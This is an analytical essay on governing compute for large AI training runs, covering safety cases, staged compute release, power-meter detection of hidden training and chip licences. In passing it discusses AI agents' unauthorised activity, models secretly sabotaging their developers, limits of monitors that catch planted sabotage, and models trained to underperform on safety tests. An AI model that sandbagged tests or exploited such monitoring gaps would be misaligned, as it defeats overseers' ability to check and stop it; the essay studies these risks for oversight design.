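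A developer that hardly monitors its models will find few incidents, so a clean record can be a bad sign. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, partly because it reviewed its models' activity broadly. A reviewer should ask what share of the model's activity the developer monitored, and treat a low number of incidents as good evidence only if that share is high. thezvi wants developers to also count attempts that a safeguard stopped or the model abandoned. That record would better predict the behaviour of a more capable model, which might succeed where the earlier one failed.

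The developer would supply its conditions for stopping the run, to support its claim that it will halt before a problem becomes serious. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such conditions in the policies of three leading companies, which said they would stop development if their protections were insufficient. OpenAI similarly promised in September 2026 to slow or stop when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. These promises are hard to enforce because the developer decides what counts as "insufficient" or "unacceptable". A better condition would name a test, a score and a person with the authority to stop the run.

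The developer also needs a way to carry out the decision. IT之家 describes an OpenAI control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to write its own. A reviewer could ask for an unannounced drill, which would show how fast the control works after a command, but not how long staff would take to notice a problem and decide to use it.

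### A safety case for one claim

A safety case connects the ten separate documents into an argument that the project is safe. It starts with a claim, gives the evidence for it, and states the assumptions that link the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a long-standing tool of safety-critical industries and defines them in terms of deploying a system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also applies them to the decision to train a model. Two of its four kinds of argument are that a system is wholly unable to cause a catastrophe and that the measures controlling it are strong enough to prevent one.

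Before training, a developer can argue fairly convincingly that a small model will be unable to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can yet measure the relevant abilities for a very large model, so the developer would probably have to rely on its control measures instead.

For example, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside groups examine its work, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims, including the claim that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

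To support that claim, a developer could show that graders never saw the model's written reasoning, so training gave the model no direct reason to hide its plans. It could cite OpenAI research finding that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought. It could also plant examples of sabotage in the records and measure how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught all 300 planted examples, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most about 1% of examples of the same kind.

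The weakest assumption is in the phrase "of the same kind". Planted examples cover only the sabotage that testers thought of, written in the way they expected. The claim assumes that a future model's sabotage will look similar and that the model will still write down its reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so the assumption is least secure for the large run the applicant wants to start. A developer could partly test it by measuring the monitor's success on models of increasing size. If the monitor caught 99%, 97% and 92% of planted examples as the models grew, the reviewer would have good reason to refuse a much larger run until the monitor improved.

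Apollo's team of six will have better evidence than an ordinary reviewer would get from an application. OpenAI will give the team training data, checkpoints, monitoring records and access to researchers. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

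Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, says that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. For most compute requests, a short argument about the one or two most serious risks would be more sensible.

### OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement-learning runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

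The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that would follow. A colleague would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run.

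OpenAI would give the documentation to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check it. If someone discovered a problem that undermined the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company would activate a plan to pause every affected run. It would also pause a run automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a priority alert in time. The dissenting report is probably the easiest of these measures to copy. A public computing centre could ask a researcher from another university to write one for each of its largest projects, which would take a few days' work.

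At the time, OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. The September recommendations cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's initial training or its later use inside and outside the company.

thezvi thought the recommendations would be a great improvement if OpenAI implemented them fully, but doubted that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the reliance on lists, presumably because a list of known risks can omit the one that matters. He also wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes, so that power to stop a run wouldn't sit at one level of management. For a compute gate, the larger weakness is that everyone named as holding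 a veto works for the applicant.

Sean Heelan, whom the same post quotes, made a more basic objection. He says OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must take place and then tries to minimise the incidents. He thinks a developer should first guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that it is the developer's problem if the guarantee is hard to give. thezvi would accept some risk of damage that the developer could and would pay for, but not of unlimited damage. thezvi's standard is a reasonable burden of proof, because a strict guarantee would rule out nearly any experiment with an agent that could reach outside systems, but an applicant can show that possible damage is limited, for example by showing that the model runs on machines with no route to the internet.

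The disagreement also shows that two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same file because there is no shared standard for how much evidence is enough. OpenAI has said that international standards could create common definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such standards exist, a computing centre would have to publish its own, preferably before it invites applications.

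### Requests for 10,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours

In a hypothetical case, the university laboratory now wants 1.4 million GPU-hours, the most that UKRI's open access call allowed, for its protein-design model. A student asks the same centre for 10,000 GPU-hours to train a small model that predicts how stable proteins are. The status column in the table refers to applications to public computing programmes such as ACCESS and the AIRR.

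| Part of the application | Status | 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Required now | Name and university | The same, plus everyone who will receive the model |
| Purpose | Required now | One paragraph | Intended uses and the worst likely misuse |
| Compute | GPU-hours required now; total for the model proposed | GPU-hours and any existing model used | FLOP calculated both ways, including other sources |
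| Training plan | Methods required now for larger requests; safety details proposed | Type of data | Data, filters, tasks and graders |
| Expected capabilities | Proposed | One question about hazardous uses | Forecasts from at least three pilots |
| Tests of the previous model | Proposed | Published results, if any | Results on toxin design that a reviewer can repeat |
| Safeguards | UKRI asks about ethics from 50,000 GPU-hours; the rest proposed | Code of conduct | Protections, and faults that could defeat several at once |
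| Security | Account checks required now; model security proposed | The centre's usual rules | Storage and copying of the model, plus the centre's own tests |
| Incident record | Proposed | Declaration of past breaches | Incidents, attempts and how much the laboratory monitored |
| Conditions for stopping | Proposed | The centre's usual terms | A score that halts the run and a person who can halt it |

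Laws on advanced AI already require some of the proposed items, but from much larger developers and usually later. The EU threshold, for example, is five times the laboratory's total compute. OpenAI's governance framework for the EU and Californian rules applies risk assessments to models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. Export licences require certificates about customers and chips, but not tests of what a model can do.

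The laboratory could write the first four parts mostly from documents it already has. The forecast would take more work. Its largest pilot run would use 14,000 GPU-hours, more than a whole Gateway award, so the laboratory would need compute before it could finish its application. UKRI's old Innovator rules would have offered one solution, because they allowed a trial before the full award.

Suppose the forecast of training loss is good, the previous model scored 5% on a test of toxin design, and pilot runs suggest the new one will score between 10% and 40%. The reviewer can be fairly confident that the model will work, but not that it will be safe. The laboratory could remove toxin data and run the pilots again. It could also promise to halt training if any checkpoint scored above 15%, keep the model on a secure server, and let an outside biologist write the dissenting report. Approval would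 be much easier to justify with a narrow forecast range that stayed below 15% than with a wide one that had the same midpoint.

The student would need perhaps an hour to complete the form. Asking for pilots or a safety case would be unreasonable for a project that takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and may be smaller than the laboratory's largest pilot. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are less advanced than the leading ones, similarly starts with cheap, preliminary tests and adds measures for more capable models.

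Two questions on the short form would still matter: whether the project builds on an existing model, and whether it could make a hazardous biological or chemical design easier. If the student planned to use data on toxins to adapt a powerful open model, 10,000 GPU-hours could be more than enough to produce something dangerous. The centre should send that application to a specialist, even though compute alone would not have triggered a closer review.

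## Releasing compute in stages and checking its use

A provider can release part of a large allocation and examine what the developer has made with it before deciding whether to release the rest. ACCESS and UKRI already hold back part of some awards until researchers report on their progress or show that their code works. Safety reviewers could use the same pause to test the model.

### From submission to decision

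Suppose the university laboratory submits its evidence file for the 1.4-million-GPU-hour protein-design project. The supercomputing centre checks the applicants' identities, calculates the compute and returns the file if anything is missing. An auditor then assesses the plan, and the public authority decides.

The centre also needs a way to connect the review decision to the chips it releases. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers verify the notification before granting access. In a compute gate, the centre would instead look for an approval and check that it matches the model, the people and the amount of compute in the order.

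The authority could approve the project as it stands, but it would probably attach conditions. For this laboratory, it could make the promises in the file binding, including the one to halt training if the model scored above 15% on a test of toxin design. If the laboratory can fill a gap in its evidence, such as a missing pilot run, the authority should ask for that specific item. Refusal makes sense when no available safeguard would bring the project up to the required standard. The authority should then explain what the laboratory would have to change before applying again.

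Every approval should have an expiry date, because the evidence behind it goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then in six months 1.4 million GPU-hours will achieve what would take about 2.4 times as many today. A laboratory that hadn't started by then would have to renew its approval. If its plan hadn't changed, it would only need to repeat the tests and update its incident record.

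The authority should reopen a decision early if the laboratory switches to a more capable base model, adds a new dataset or asks for more compute. It should do the same if a test reveals an ability missing from the forecast, if someone finds a security flaw, or if it learns that a statement in the file was false. Replacing a broken chip or fixing a bug shouldn't reopen the decision. The approval could list examples of both kinds of change so that the laboratory knows what to report.

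While the authority reconsiders, it can suspend the project. The centre would withhold the chips but keep the saved versions of the model, so that training could resume where it stopped. A suspension needs a time limit, perhaps ten days, within which the authority must let the project resume, add conditions or withdraw the approval. Otherwise, the authority could in effect refuse the project without having to justify its decision.

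### A release in three parts

In this hypothetical schedule, the centre releases the laboratory's compute in parts of 10%, 30% and 60%, with a review after each of the first two. The laboratory trains on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Part | GPU-hours | Training time | Total calculation by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140,000 | 5.8 days | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 30% | 420,000 | 17.5 days | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
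| 60% | 840,000 | 35 days | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first part is used to train a model with ten times the compute of the laboratory's largest pilot. The next part multiplies the total by four, and the last by two and a half. Each forecast therefore covers a smaller multiple than the one before, even though the amounts of compute keep growing.

Training takes about 58 days. If the two reviews take ten days each and the chips sit idle, the project takes 78 days, or about 34% longer. The idle chips could have supplied 480,000 GPU-hours, worth $864,000 at $1.80 an hour. A public centre could lend them to other projects during the reviews, which would save the money but not the laboratory's time. Reviews of a fixed length also lengthen short projects by a larger percentage. On 2,000 chips, training would take 29 days, and the same two reviews would make the project 69% longer.

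As with the pilot runs, the trend matters as well as the latest score. Suppose the model scores 6% on the toxin-design test after the first part and 11% after the second. Both scores are below the 15% limit, but if the score keeps growing at the same rate relative to compute, it will reach about 16% by the end of training. The authority could release only half of the final part, which would take the project to 70% of its compute and a predicted score of 14%, and then test the model again.

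A reviewer can also underestimate the capabilities of an intermediate version. Towards the end of training, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model, and this tends to improve performance. The laboratory could train a copy of the intermediate version with a reduced learning rate, and the reviewer could then test that copy.

A laboratory refused at the second review would still have a model trained on 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the biological threshold in the revoked US executive order. The centre should therefore keep every saved version on its own server until the model passes, so that the laboratory can't take it elsewhere and continue training.

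### Reviewing while training continues

The laboratory could save a version of the model for the reviewer and continue training. This would avoid the delay, but the model would keep improving during the review. In ten days, 1,000 chips supply 240,000 GPU-hours, or 17% of the allocation.

| Arrangement | Total time | Compute used when the first decision arrives | Compute used when the second decision arrives |
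|---|---|---|---|
| Chips wait during both reviews | 78 days | 10% | 40% |
| Training continues during both reviews | 58 days | 27% | 57% |
| Chips wait for the first review; the second starts ten days early | 68 days | 10% | 40% |

If training continues during both reviews, by the first decision the model will have received 2.7 times as much compute as the version the reviewer tested. By the second decision, the model that scored 11% would score about 13%, and a refusal would come too late to prevent that improvement. The centre would also have to release compute from the next part before the reviewer had approved it, so the gate would work more like an inspection that can stop training.

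Starting the second review ten days early is a reasonable compromise. The reviewer would test a version trained with 23% of the compute, and the laboratory would reach the 40% limit just as the decision was due. If the reviewer needed longer, the chips would sit idle until the decision. However, the authority would release the last 60% without seeing test results from the most recent version. It could partly fix this by running a short set of automated tests at the limit and keeping the chips idle if the scores were higher than forecast.

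The first review shouldn't overlap with training, because it's the first look at a model much larger than any pilot and the most likely time for a forecasting mistake to show up.

### Comparing a declared run with the records

Between reviews, the centre can check its records to see whether the laboratory is running what it declared. Providers already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance. The table shows what the laboratory might declare for the first part.

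| Record | Declared | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 140,000 | Failed runs, or a second model |
| Job size | One job on all 1,000 chips | Several smaller models, or many copies of a finished one |
| Power | At most 98 megawatt-hours for the chips, in a regular cycle | Idle chips, or a different kind of work |
| Network traffic | Constant exchange between chips, little with the outside | Serving users, generating data, or copying the model out |

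Chip-hours are the most reliable of these records because the provider counts them itself. A customer can change its software to alter its power use or network traffic, though this will probably slow its work. Many mismatches will have innocent causes. If 200 chips fail for a day, for example, the job will run on fewer chips and use less power. The centre should ask the laboratory for an explanation before it reports a problem.

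None of these records shows what the model is for or what it can do. Hardware that observes the computation more closely has a similar limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of chips that search a computer system for security holes but cannot determine whether their owner wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

Records can also help show that a developer hasn't run jobs it didn't report. In a method called compute accounting, the developer lists every job and shows that together the jobs account for all the available compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how chips could support this by issuing a certificate for each piece of work. If a verifier knows how many chips a developer has, and that the chips ran almost continuously, the developer can account for all of the chips' use only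 by disclosing every certificate.

Small gaps in the accounts matter a lot at large sites. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If it accounts for 95% of them, the missing 5% is 3.6 million chip-hours, more than twice the laboratory's entire request.

### Detecting undeclared training from power

An authority may not trust a company's own records, especially if the company owns the data centre. The authority could install its own meters instead. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle.

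Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre that claimed to be running finished models but was secretly training a model. When the operator made no effort to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings a second. They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day.

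In small training experiments, the same disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for the protein-design model, its training would take 2.7 to 5.1 million GPU-hours instead of 1.4 million. A customer who rented the chips would have to explain the extra hours to the provider, so the two kinds of record complement each other. An owner with spare chips wouldn't have to explain the extra hours to a provider.

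These results come entirely from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that their meter detects a regular cycle, which other kinds of work can also produce. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a real chip, an Nvidia H200, with a probe clamped to its power supply. He first recorded the chip doing what had been declared, either running a trained model or sitting idle. A detector then flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

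That is impressive for a detector that had never seen an example of training, but one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip would mean about 114 an hour across 1,000 chips. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised alarms together, as would happen in a large training run. Kimpson tested only a single chip and a small model, and didn't test an operator who adapted to the detector.

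The method depends on a recording that contains all of the declared work and nothing else. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the detector raises constant alarms and inspectors soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording.

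Both methods would help little with the laboratory's main run, because the laboratory has permission to train, but they could help an authority confirm that a suspended project had stopped. Outsiders had no such evidence when OpenAI put its largest run on hold in August 2026. Even with these methods, the smaller runs that continued would have made the readings harder to interpret.

### Licences that the chip enforces

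A supercomputing centre can simply switch off a customer's access. Nobody can do this from outside to a developer that owns its chips, so researchers have proposed building the limit into the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a scheme with a licence, a meter and a way of restricting the chip. It would work like this:

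1. The authority writes a digital licence that identifies one chip and the amount of work it may do, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its permanent memory. It rejects a licence that is forged, old or meant for another chip.
3. A meter on the chip counts its use and subtracts it from the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops.
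5. The owner requests another licence, and the authority decides whether to grant it.

For the first part of the laboratory's allocation, each of the 1,000 chips would receive a licence for 140 hours. The chips would all stop after using 10% of the total allocation, and the authority would sign licences for another 420 hours each only if the model passed its review. The owner wouldn't need to connect the chips to the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that someone could carry the new licence into the data centre on a physical drive.

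The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moving to and from memory, energy, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that time a chip's work). O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. But cycles measure time more than work. A chip at 50% utilisation performs a quarter more FLOP in 140 hours than at 40%. Using several meters would give a better estimate and make tampering easier to notice.

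*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in every chip. Each circuit would control an essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and would have a usage allowance. The allowance would start at zero when the chip powered on, rise with each valid licence and fall with use. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

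The chip stops by default because its owner could block a remote command to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore say the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to let its licence expire. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar rule for reporting, under which a chip loses some functions if nobody confirms receipt of its certificates.

A simple licence limits how much a chip is used but not what it runs, so the laboratory could spend its 140 hours on a different model. To address this, Petrie and colleagues propose flexible guarantees, which would seal a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip and issue a receipt for each step of the computation. Adding up the receipts would give the total FLOP used to train one model, even across thousands of chips.

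The extra processor could also enforce rules. It might require a licence only for large training runs, granted after an audit. It could also run safety tests at regular intervals and halt training if a score was too high, which would automate the laboratory's 15% limit. Petrie and colleagues caution that a developer could train its model to underperform on these tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult unsolved problem. They also suggest that a chip could always perform a basic set of harmless tasks, so that the authority couldn't disable it completely by withholding a licence.

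*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using chip licences as part of a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training. The licence issuers would have far more power than a computing centre has over its own machines.

### What exists and what would have to be built

Companies already use some of the components. Intel sells licences that unlock features of its chips, and modern GPUs track many of the quantities that a licence could limit. Ordinary computers also check the signature on their basic software before starting. But nobody has combined these components into a system that limits AI training.

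Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, tracks chips without licensing them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

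Even if it becomes law, the act won't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) says that Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

It isn't clear how hard even tracking chips would be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

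Licences would be harder to build because the chip's owner may be the attacker. Most chip security protects owners from outsiders, but an owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with the meter or the part that restricts the chip. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie recommends that the key work only when several independent parties use it together.

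The hardware must also be extremely reliable. If each chip stopped by mistake once every ten years, a 1,000-chip run would have about 16 mistaken stops in 58 days, and a site with 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. Since every chip in a training run waits for the slowest, one failure can hold up all the others. Developers would also want proof that the mechanism didn't leak their models or data.

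Existing chips are the biggest obstacle to introducing licences soon, because new designs take years to reach the market and owners then take more years to replace their old chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely. In the meantime, companies keep buying chips without it. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, the most optimistic predicted production at scale within two years, while the most pessimistic said it was totally impossible to build a system that rival states could rely on.

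Some current chips might be able to accept licences after an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. This would be much faster, but Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. It could still be good enough for companies that broadly intend to comply, with inspections as a backup. A government that expected another state to cheat would need more secure hardware.

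### Stopping at the next stage or cutting off a running job

An authority that finds a problem can withhold the next part of the allocation or stop the job immediately. Waiting for the next stage causes less disruption, because the laboratory has already planned for a review and will have saved the model. But if the authority found the problem at the start of the 30% part, the laboratory would train for another 17.5 days and use 420,000 GPU-hours before the next stage. No stage follows the final part, so an authority that couldn't stop a running job would have to let it finish.

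If a training run is cut off, a laboratory that saves the model every hour loses at most 1,000 GPU-hours of work, worth $1,800. Keeping the chips idle afterwards costs much more, about $43,000 a day. Cutting off a finished model that people are using could do more harm, because it could interrupt a hospital's work or break a service that thousands of customers depend on.

The centre should cut off a job when waiting could cause serious harm, for example if the model has reached systems outside its isolated environment, someone is copying it without permission, or the customer has lied about its identity. If the model is attacking other systems, staff should disconnect the network first, then save the records and stop the job. The authority could review the decision within a day or two. A late report or a borderline test score can usually wait for the next stage.

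Letting a chip licence expire would stop work more slowly than a provider's own switch. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt legitimate work. With a three-day licence, the laboratory's 1,000 chips could run for another 72,000 GPU-hours after the authority decided to stop them, about 5% of the project. A one-day licence would reduce this to 24,000 GPU-hours but leave less time to fix a broken connection. If a developer owns its chips, the authority could combine short licences with a legal order to stop at once, and use the power meters to check that the developer obeyed.

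## Delay, unequal burdens and abuse of the power to refuse

A review costs a developer money even if the authority approves its project. The protein-design laboratory would need staff time to run pilots, prepare forecasts and answer the auditor's questions, and its chips could sit idle between stages at a cost of up to $864,000. Reviewers' time costs money too. British operators reported spending up to 100 hours on an allocation review. If each safety review took that long, 40 reviews would occupy more than two people for a year. Safety reviews would probably take longer because someone has to repeat the developer's tests.

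Abandoned projects are harder to count, since a developer who expects a long wait may never apply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed US technology exporters in early 2026. According to its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, several companies had stopped pursuing some business because they couldn't predict how long a licence would take. A fifth were restructuring their operations to avoid certain controlled items. Developers might similarly shrink a project to keep it just below a compute threshold.

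### Waiting times for export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 export licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The average was 38 days in 2023 and 60 in 2024. BIS calls its processing expeditious, noting that the rules allow 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

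Companies report much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, 56% of respondents said their average wait was over 180 days. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed members of industry for the US-China Business Council in July and found that 66% had been waiting at least three months for a licence, and 31% for one to two years. Even for allies such as Canada and Japan, chip licences took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

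BIS and the companies could both be right. The BIS average covers everything from firearms to fracking equipment, and it includes only applications that BIS has finished processing. If an agency decides 80 of 100 applications in 50 days each and leaves the other 20 undecided for a year, its average for processed applications is still 50 days. Each survey had only 31 respondents, and the surveys probably overstate delays because the companies with the worst delays had the most reason to answer.

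People disagree about the causes of the delays. In a July letter for the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised BIS for processing 20% fewer applications than its 2019–2023 average. Transport Topics reports that BIS had lost 19% of its staff since 2024, and that senior officials had gained the power to block almost any licence. A person familiar with the bureau attributed the lower output to the shutdown and a 15% fall in applications, and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. Several companies told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding applications for China at the final stage until its leaders settled their policy.

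A safety authority would have much less work than BIS. Belfield's training licence, for example, would produce at most 20 applications a year. A domestic developer's application also wouldn't have to wait for a decision about trade with China. But the authority would also be short of experts, and its shortage could be worse than BIS's. CSIS's respondents complained that BIS had too few staff who understood semiconductors, and fewer people know how to test an advanced AI model than understand semiconductors. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), BIS hadn't planned its long-term staffing since 2016, although its workload had grown a lot. A safety authority that opened before hiring its experts would start with a backlog.

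Britain is a more encouraging comparison. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the unit closed 66% of standard applications in its newer system within 20 working days, or about a month, and 92% within 60. It missed its targets of 70% and 99%. It refused only 4% of standard licences.

Even BIS's official average of 62 days is more than twice as long as a 10^26 FLOP training run would take on 100,000 H100s. A 180-day wait could partly defeat the purpose of the review, because algorithms might improve enough in that time for a laboratory that started near the threshold to get the same result without needing approval.

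### Who bears the cost

Large developers can spread the cost of an application over far more compute than small ones can. The next table uses hypothetical costs of $100,000 to prepare an evidence file and $1.80 per GPU-hour of compute.

| Project | Cost of compute | Evidence file as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 GPU-hours | $270,000 | 37% |
| 1.4 million GPU-hours | $2.5 million | 4% |
| 7 million GPU-hours | $12.6 million | 0.8% |
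| 70 million GPU-hours | $126 million | 0.08% |

The largest run would need a much longer file, but even a file costing ten times as much would add less than 1% to the run's cost.

Universities often don't pay for their allocations, so they would mostly lose time. A 62-day wait would use up a third of a six-month UKRI project if its end date were fixed, and a 180-day wait would use up a sixth of a three-year doctorate. Checks on foreign researchers could add to the delay. Zheng reports that 35% of companies complained of slow licences for sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, and that some had trouble staffing research projects as a result.

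Start-ups also have to worry about investors and lenders. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's advice on the November compute rule, warns that a late licence can delay a data centre, reduce its revenue and make its debts harder to repay. A company with large profits can bear those risks itself, but a start-up would probably have to pay more to borrow or promise the lender that it would get approval by a certain date.

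Companies with money can also find out more about their applications. Nearly all of CSIS's respondents had full-time compliance staff, and several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn where their applications stood. Transport Topics reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told companies complaining of delays to call him to get a licence approved, but a two-person start-up is unlikely to have that kind of access.

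Critics of compute gating can therefore argue that it would entrench the largest developers. Those companies could afford the paperwork, and if review applied only to public or rented compute, they could avoid it by using their own chips. They would also keep the models they trained before the rule began, while new competitors waited for permission to train theirs.

Supporters reply that a high threshold would spare nearly everyone else. That is convincing for a rule like Belfield's, which would cover runs above 10^26 FLOP whoever owned the chips, because no university project in the public programmes comes close to that amount. The reply is unconvincing if the review applies only to public computing, where no applicant has a large data centre of its own. It also weakens if the authority lowers the threshold as algorithms improve, or sets a separate one for biology low enough to cover academic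 projects.

Exempting companies with low revenue, as some state laws do, would protect start-ups from the cost of review. But a toxin-design model is as dangerous from a small company as from a large one, so an authority that wants to prevent misuse would do better to pay for the small company's review.

### Refusing safe projects and approving dangerous ones

Reviewers can refuse a safe project or approve a dangerous one. If dangerous projects are rare, even a fairly accurate review will refuse more safe projects than dangerous ones.

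In a hypothetical case, an authority reviews 1,000 projects, of which 10 are dangerous. Its reviewers flag 90% of the dangerous projects and clear 90% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged projects are dangerous, or one in twelve. In general,

share of flagged projects that are dangerous = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

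where p is the share of all projects that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous projects that reviewers flag, and f is the share of safe projects they flag by mistake. If p were 10% instead of 1%, half of the flagged projects would be dangerous. It therefore helps to sort projects by compute and field before the review begins, provided that the sorting removes mostly safe ones. Nobody knows the real value of p for large compute requests.

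If a second, independent review of the 108 flagged projects were equally accurate, the authority would refuse about 10 safe projects instead of 99. But it would also clear one of the nine dangerous projects that the first review had caught, so two dangerous projects would get their compute instead of one. The improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both relied on the same faulty test of toxin design, the second review would add little.

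Dangerous projects would also be rare in any one round of applications. If UKRI reviewed 40 large projects in a round and 1% of such projects were dangerous, reviewers would flag about four safe projects each time, and two rounds out of three would contain no dangerous project. After several rounds with only false alarms, reviewers might start to treat every alarm as false.

Whether the authority should refuse a flagged project depends on how much harm a dangerous project would do and how much value would be lost by refusing a safe one. If the project has a one-in-twelve chance of being dangerous, refusal is worthwhile when the harm would be more than eleven times the value of a safe project. For a project worth $2.5 million, that threshold is about $28 million. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would do far more damage than that, but one that helped people write convincing spam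 might not. In the spam case, a reviewer should usually approve the project with conditions instead of refusing it.

The two mistakes also hurt different people. A developer loses its work when a reviewer refuses a safe project, and patients may lose a medicine they never hear about. If a reviewer approves a dangerous project, most of the victims may be people who had no part in the application. Because the developer gains from approval and would bear only some of the harm, it has a reason to understate the danger.

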